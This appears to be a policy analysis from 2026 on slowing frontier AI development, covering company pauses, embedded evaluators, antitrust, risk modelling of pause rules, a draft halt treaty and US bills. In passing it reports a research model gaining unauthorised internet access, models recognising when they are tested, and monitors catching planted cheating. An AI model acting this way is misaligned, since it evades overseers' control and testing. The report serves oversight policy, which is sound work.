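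On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no law, common auditor or standard testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves, and reports that Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. The administration therefore supports checks on models but opposes limits on the pace of development.

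China's government also talks about AI safety without promising to slow down. Its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, but it weakens the claim that the country's leaders would never discuss the danger.

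Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Expectations for the first meeting were low, according to Volz and Metz. It produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the second, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

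An incident hotline could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it would not slow either country. Neither side could check compliance with a vague phrase about guardrails. Lifland wants American companies to pause their research as soon as possible, to show that the United States is serious, before negotiations begin. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan would test China's intentions directly, but every month of failed talks would reduce the American lead.

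### Promises and pauses

No leading company announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. Musk, who had signed it, started a rival company, xAI, that year. In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he was describing the company's existing schedule, and OpenAI went on improving GPT-4. A gap between large training runs is weak evidence of restraint unless the company had planned to start sooner.

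The pauses of 2026 are better evidence because companies interrupted work already under way or planned. On 18 August, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

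These halts show that a leading developer can stop its most important work and use the time to fix a specific fault. OpenAI didn't fall behind its competitors either, since in November GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the best model on Epoch AI's index. But each halt lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI decided by itself when the problem was solved. Tightening network access is also much easier than changing what a model tends to do. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year over a problem it didn't know how to fix.

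Two AI companies have loosened their written safety commitments. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, but dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. In 2025, as 80,000 Hours recounts, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause reflects a prisoner's dilemma, because one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone. Better tests or new knowledge of how attacks work can justify revising a threshold, but a revision deserves suspicion when it makes the rule easier to meet just as a model is about to cross the threshold.

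Anthropic's recent delay is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule. The author does believe that the company postponed something, because in October it had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

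### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could resolve some of those doubts. They could see when a training run starts, who is using a new model and whether the company keeps to its waiting period. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan in September, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

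Both companies have since begun. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. thezvi describes this in *AI #197* as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

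These evaluators have less power than bank supervisors, who have legal authority. An evaluator works under a contract with the company and can only report what it finds. Full access doesn't guarantee a clear conclusion either, as METR found when it tried to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. Evaluators can much more easily check facts such as the date a run started or the number of people assigned to safety, so a promise stated in those terms is easier to verify than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

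### Antitrust law

Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly look like a cartel to their customers. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that when the companies' leaders publicly supported a slowdown, this amounted to such an agreement.

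Each company remains free to slow down on its own and explain why. The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar public statements are weak evidence of that. A shared timetable for training runs would be much riskier. Even a weak lawsuit may make company lawyers reluctant to allow discussion of dates with rivals, and the companies would need that information to trust one another.

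Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman says safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies could use a safety exemption to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the same limit for every developer, since companies then wouldn't need to make a deal with each other.

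### Do the leaders gain from restraint?

The lawsuit reflects a wider suspicion that leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7% that morning. Its author can't tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement, because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes the same day, which forces index funds to buy the shares. The products that earn money now, including Fable 5.2, still came out on schedule. Anthropic delayed a training run that customers can't see and the general release of some newer models, which it is holding back until it has better filters against misuse.

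Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In October he cited Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months. If his account is right, that was a real sacrifice, though releasing a dangerous hacking tool might also have driven customers away. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also objects to its strategy of setting an example while leading the field, because trying to stay ahead pushes its rivals to go faster.

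It is easier to work out whom a rule would hurt than to establish the motives behind it. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier hurts the leader first and lets others catch up. A fixed audit cost hurts smaller companies more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million pays 20%. Fist and colleagues want policies that avoid disadvantaging cautious developers or concentrating power in a few companies. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to consider these effects when writing rules.

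The same suspicion applies between countries. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Chinese officials could reasonably read a proposal to pace frontier AI development while tightening export controls as a plan to keep China in second place. They would probably want something in return for agreeing, and it isn't clear what the United States would offer.

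### Signs that a slowdown is failing

The simplest sign that a slowdown wasn't working would be capability rising as fast as before. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has been going up by about 14 points a year. If a slowdown were meant to halve that rate, the highest score should rise by 3.5 points in six months instead of 7. Individual scores are often uncertain by two or three points, so the difference would barely be detectable after six months, but it should be after a year. The index also covers only public models. If a company released less while its internal models improved at the old rate, it would have delayed its products without slowing development, and only someone inside the company would know.

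Safety research could stall even if capabilities advanced more slowly. Evaluators could check whether models recognise less often that they are being tested, whether monitors catch more of the cheating that testers plant, and whether safety research received the promised staff and computing power. If none of these had improved after a year, a longer delay would be hard to justify without a different research plan. Better scores on old tests would be weak evidence of progress, because a model can learn to pass them.

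Compliance is likely to fail first in small ways. A company might label more and more of its research as safety work, loosen a threshold shortly before a release, or let evaluators' reports come out late and heavily redacted. Another might miss the agreed dates and face no consequences. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but a rival that sees several of them has good reason to stop slowing its own development.

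Governments should track the average lead over rivals across several releases, using private tests, because a single new open-weight model can shrink the lead over such models by weeks in a day. If the average lead fell from eight months to four in half a year and kept falling at that rate, Chinese companies would draw level with American ones about six months later. American companies would have to start deciding well before then whether to speed up or seek an agreement, since training runs and negotiations both take months.

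## Choosing what to slow, by how much and until when

A government that wants to slow AI has to restrict something its inspectors can observe. They can find chips fairly easily, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. They would have more trouble telling safety research from other research, and no instrument can measure a company's risk of causing a catastrophe.

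In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, published four kinds of rule for American developers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) examined what inspectors would need to observe under each. The table adds a fifth kind, a limit that takes effect when a model passes a test.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors have to observe |
|---|---|---|
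| Fixed pause | No work on stronger models for 12 months | Whether any compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Researchers use only models at least nine months old | Which model the researchers use |
| Monthly risk cap | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |
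| Capability trigger | Development stops when a model passes a stated test | Test results that reflect the model's full ability |

The example shares would leave a company 5% of its compute for making models more capable. But teaching a model to follow instructions better makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as safety research. Publishing the research helps outsiders judge what it was for. A lag is easier to check because a company's computers can record which model handled each request.

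The risk cap targets the danger most directly but is the hardest to enforce. Experts' estimates of catastrophe risk range from a few per cent to over 90%, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a company had exceeded it. The example figure of 1% a month is also less strict than it sounds, because three companies that each stayed at that level would together create a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year.

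A capability trigger doesn't require an estimate of that risk, but its threshold needs to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose testing takes two months and time horizons double every four months. By the time the results arrive, the developer's latest model will have a horizon about 40% longer than the tested model's. The threshold should therefore be no higher than about 70% of the dangerous horizon, and lower still if models can recognise the test.

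### Two sources of danger

Gan separates state hazard, the danger from a model of a given capability being in the world, from step hazard, the danger from creating a more capable model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. State hazard grows with every month the model runs, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed.

Slowing development does not by itself reduce the hazard from existing models or from each improvement. Suppose existing models carry a 1% hazard of catastrophe each month, and developers make ten improvements that each add a one-time hazard of 1%. If they make them in ten months, the hazards add up to 20%, which means about an 18% chance of catastrophe. If they take twenty months, the hazards add up to 30% and the chance rises to about 26%. The slower schedule is safer only if research in the extra time cuts the total hazard by more than a third.

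Gan gets a similar result in a full simulation where safety research achieves nothing. In that simulation, minimum compute shares that delay progress by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points. The lag raises the risk more because most of its delay comes late, when the models in use are already very dangerous.

A government that sets a pause or a compute share knows the delay in advance but not how much safety it will get. If it sets a risk cap instead, it limits the danger but doesn't know how long the delay will be. In Gan's main scenario the delay under a cap is 12 months, but it would be 25 if safety research were half as productive and 52 if it were a quarter as productive. A government that worries mostly about rivals would probably prefer the known delay.

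Gan then tried the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum compute shares lowered the chance of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 points. An early pause that moved research compute to safety also lowered it in every version, by 21 to 68 points. The lag's effect ranged from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall, and the cap's from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. These results favour rules that increase safety research early over rules that mainly delay the last steps.

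### Learning first and developing later

Gan's main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The developer uses half its compute to improve models, 45% to serve customers and 5% to do safety research.

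In the policy Gan studies most closely, the developer spends the first 12 months only on safety research, making no stronger models and serving no customers. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer has four times as much. It can then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Every advance arrives a year late, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

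Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, even though they get no service for the first 30 months. The loss is this small because better models and more compute make later services far more valuable. At full speed, the first two years supply only about 7% of the five-year total. But the 13% figure understates the harm to customers such as hospitals, which couldn't go two and a half years without their software, however good the later services were.

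The 13% is too high in another respect, because Gan counts services as if no catastrophe would interrupt them. If we assume a catastrophe would end them, customers could expect about 80% of the five-year value under the slow policy (92% of 87%), but little more than 25% at full speed.

The developer can keep serving customers if safety research is productive enough. In a gentler version, it learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its compute. Customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of the value over the first two. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%, with less room for error.

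Gan works out how much error a government could tolerate if it promised both to keep the monthly risk under the cap and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without protection, the most capable model would carry about 57 times the monthly risk the cap allows, so safety researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all of the developer's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

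| Lowest productivity the government must allow for, relative to Gan's assumption | Can it keep both promises? | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes, with no customer service for 30 months | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with the gentler version | 4.1% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, either. Gan chose a value at which a year's pause would lower the 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's judgment of what strict safety reviews could achieve. At that value, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. The fall to 8% therefore follows from one group's guesses about danger and safety, and isn't evidence that a real pause would work.

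A lower starting risk would make the policy less attractive. If full-speed development carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, a figure near the survey medians, the same policy would cut it to about 0.6%. Customers would lose just as much service, but the risk would fall by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

The policy also depends on lessons from early models protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the policy would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. Bostrom's preference for a late pause would then be more plausible. Gan tested a 12-month pause in a case where half the knowledge fades and stronger models make safety research three times as productive. Starting the pause after nine months was best, but it lowered the final risk only to 27%, from 30% if the pause started at once. Starting after about 16 months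 would be a large mistake, because the model that people kept running during the pause would already be very dangerous.

### Chips that build up during a pause

Data centres can keep growing while training stops. In Gan's scenario, a developer that resumes after a year with its usual share of compute has four times as many resources for research, which makes the research twice as fast. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only about five months.

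This catching up can reduce the danger even if nobody learns anything during the pause. The developer waits while its model is still weak, which adds little risk, and then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In the scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance instead, because running the existing model during the pause adds more risk than the time saved later removes.

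This benefit depends on a step being no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. Staff who rushed through several generations would probably check each one less carefully. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if chips sit idle under an international agreement, progress could become extremely fast as soon as the agreement lapses. If hurried steps are much more dangerous, the build-up could cancel what the pause achieved.

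A government could prevent the rush by limiting the absolute amount of compute for capability research when a pause ends. Limiting the share of a company's compute would do much less, since half of its compute after the pause may be four times as much as half was before. In Gan's learn-first policy, the developer keeps research compute to its original schedule and uses the extra chips for safety, so they help instead of adding to the danger.

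### Agreements that stop development

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would pause frontier research together. A "hardwired pause" would instead restrict chips that can train models. Inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and shipments, which are easier to watch than the software inside every data centre. But companies already own huge numbers of these chips, and an existing model can help with AI research without new training.

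*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Like Soares, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies could keep running the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the 10^24 limit, but couldn't train another model on that scale.

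To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues propose tracking old chips as well as new ones, because even a small part of the world's supply might be enough for a secret project.

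The treaty would also ban some research, since better methods reduce the compute a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a little over four years of research would let an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations match a run of 10^24 today. A single breakthrough could make this happen much sooner. They give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which by itself brought about two years' worth of compute savings.

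Governments would check compliance with the research ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating powers that governments could abuse. They consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, fewer than a dozen people might hold enormous power. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is without a treaty. Someone who expects it in 30 years has much less reason to accept inspections now.

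Existing models have also become harder to exempt from a halt since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They warned that a halt should come before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a model is close. The longer governments wait, the less confidently they can promise that a halt would affect only new models.

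### Pacing without a full stop

Fist and colleagues, of the Institute for Progress, prefer conditional pacing, in which companies would shift researchers to safety work only once automated research passed a danger threshold. Companies would lose little if it never did. But it can be hard to tell whether a threshold has been passed, and METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed a similar one. A government could allow for such disagreement by acting as soon as evaluators' range of estimates includes the threshold, without waiting for the central estimate to reach it.

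In September Amodei argued for pacing in general, and in November he proposed five principles for a law. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and the government could block any of these steps. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the two principles that limit speed. A company would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

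The waiting period would matter more as AI took over research. If a company needs six months to build a new generation, a 90-day wait extends the cycle to nine months at most. If automation cut the work to one month, the same wait would extend the cycle to four. A company that used each model to build the next could complete only about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. It could still make each generation a larger advance, which would give evaluators more to understand at once.

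Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says an agency could extend the wait. In it, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could stop it. Courts, published reasons and time limits on orders could reduce that risk. thezvi worries instead that officials would have too little power. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, and tests achieve nothing unless somebody acts on the results.

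Amodei's principles go further than the draft bill his company had shared with Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft let the government block a model only if the model threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and a federal judge had to approve the order. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei wrote in November that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can add to.

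California may use that freedom to limit compute. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes recommendations under which companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, and the state could cap the share that AI systems use for AI research. These recommendations are the closest any government has come to the compute-share rules Gan studied. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel research to escape the cap. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, left the cap out when he listed the recommendations he welcomed. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

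### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the first bill in Congress to address pacing directly. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast capabilities grow or how much compute and other resources go into frontier development. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban fully automated research.

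*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text. Most measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, which is the length of the full-speed period in Gan's scenario. Only the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

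Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the tests. If the requirement covers only release, a company could still use an unapproved model in its own research. Such a rule would protect the public from a dangerous product but do little about AI research that moves too fast for people to oversee.

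The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. According to Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safeguards. Representative Greg Casar, one of its sponsors, answered Amodei's essay by arguing for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. The bill avoids having to choose a safe speed, but officials would still have to recognise a forbidden system before a company finished building it.

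None of these bills is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation, but divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Even a popular bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Effects on hospitals and banks

Most of these proposals would let hospitals and banks keep their existing models, though some would add monitoring or allow an emergency shutdown.

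| Proposal | What it restricts | What starts the restriction | What ends it | Existing models in hospitals and banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Frontier research | An American–Chinese agreement | The pause is temporary | Stay in use |
| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train models | A rule on chips | A change in that rule | Stay in use on permitted chips |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | A treaty | Evidence that development is safe, possibly after decades | Stay in use, with monitoring of large chip clusters |
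| Institute for Progress | The pace of automated research | Research passing a danger threshold | No fixed date | Stay in use |
| Amodei's principles | New frontier models and their use in AI research | A planned training run or a new model | Passing tests and completing the wait | Stay in use |
| SAFE AI Act | Deployment and, if the agency chooses, the growth of capability | Failed tests, agency limits or an emergency | Meeting the government's standards | Normally stay in use; an emergency order could stop them |
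| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | A planned release | Government approval | Stay in use unless the government finds them dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and advanced development | The law taking effect | Safeguards end the pause; the ban is permanent | Depends on how the law defines forbidden systems |

The last row is uncertain because the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits of superintelligence. The magazine Reason claimed in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A hospital could lose its current model if the model had one of the listed traits, even though nobody considers it superintelligent. Explicitly exempting models already in use would remove that risk, but it could protect a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

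Existing models also need repairs. If a bank discovers that its model reveals customers' data, the supplier may have to train the model further to fix it. A pause on all compute that "trains or improves" a model would forbid that repair. Lawmakers could allow small training runs for security and accuracy, and have inspectors check that the retrained model has no dangerous new abilities. Small medical systems, such as programs that read mammograms, should be easier to exempt because they need far less compute than a frontier model.

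Customers might even gain from minimum compute shares. In the AI Futures Project's example, they would get 70% of a company's compute, compared with the 45% Gan assumes with development at full speed. That gain would last only if investors kept building data centres.

Unlike most of these proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act targets systems already in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. A bank or hospital that depended on the system would then need a second supplier or a way to work without AI.

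The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. It would apparently not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased model, although the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A rule can therefore affect thousands of ordinary users and still miss dangers that start inside a laboratory.

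### Deciding when to resume

A fixed date is the simplest way to end a pause, and everyone can check it, but it arrives whether or not the models have become safer. A risk cap limits the danger in each month but not the total. In Gan's scenario, a developer could stay at the cap for all 30 months and reach a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's learn-first policy ends with a much lower risk because the monthly danger stays far below the cap for most of that time. A limit on total risk would prevent the monthly risks from adding up to such a high level, though assessors would still have to estimate the total.

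Scher and colleagues suggest much more demanding conditions for ending their treaty: a strong field of alignment research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, controls against misuse, and a development project under international monitoring. These conditions would be hard for a single company to fake. But researchers may be unable to show that a method works on superintelligence while the treaty bans building anything close to it. The monitored project could help by testing slightly stronger models one at a time, if governments let it start before the evidence was complete.

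Somebody also has to decide whether developers have met the conditions. Companies would profit from an early restart, while officials might wait too long, because the public would blame them if a system they approved caused a disaster but might never notice that a treatment had arrived late. A law could require a decision by a set date, with published reasons and a right of appeal, and keep the restriction in place if the evidence was still too weak. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause ends only when a department that doesn't yet exist has set safeguards. If Congress passed the ban but never funded the department, the pause could last indefinitely.
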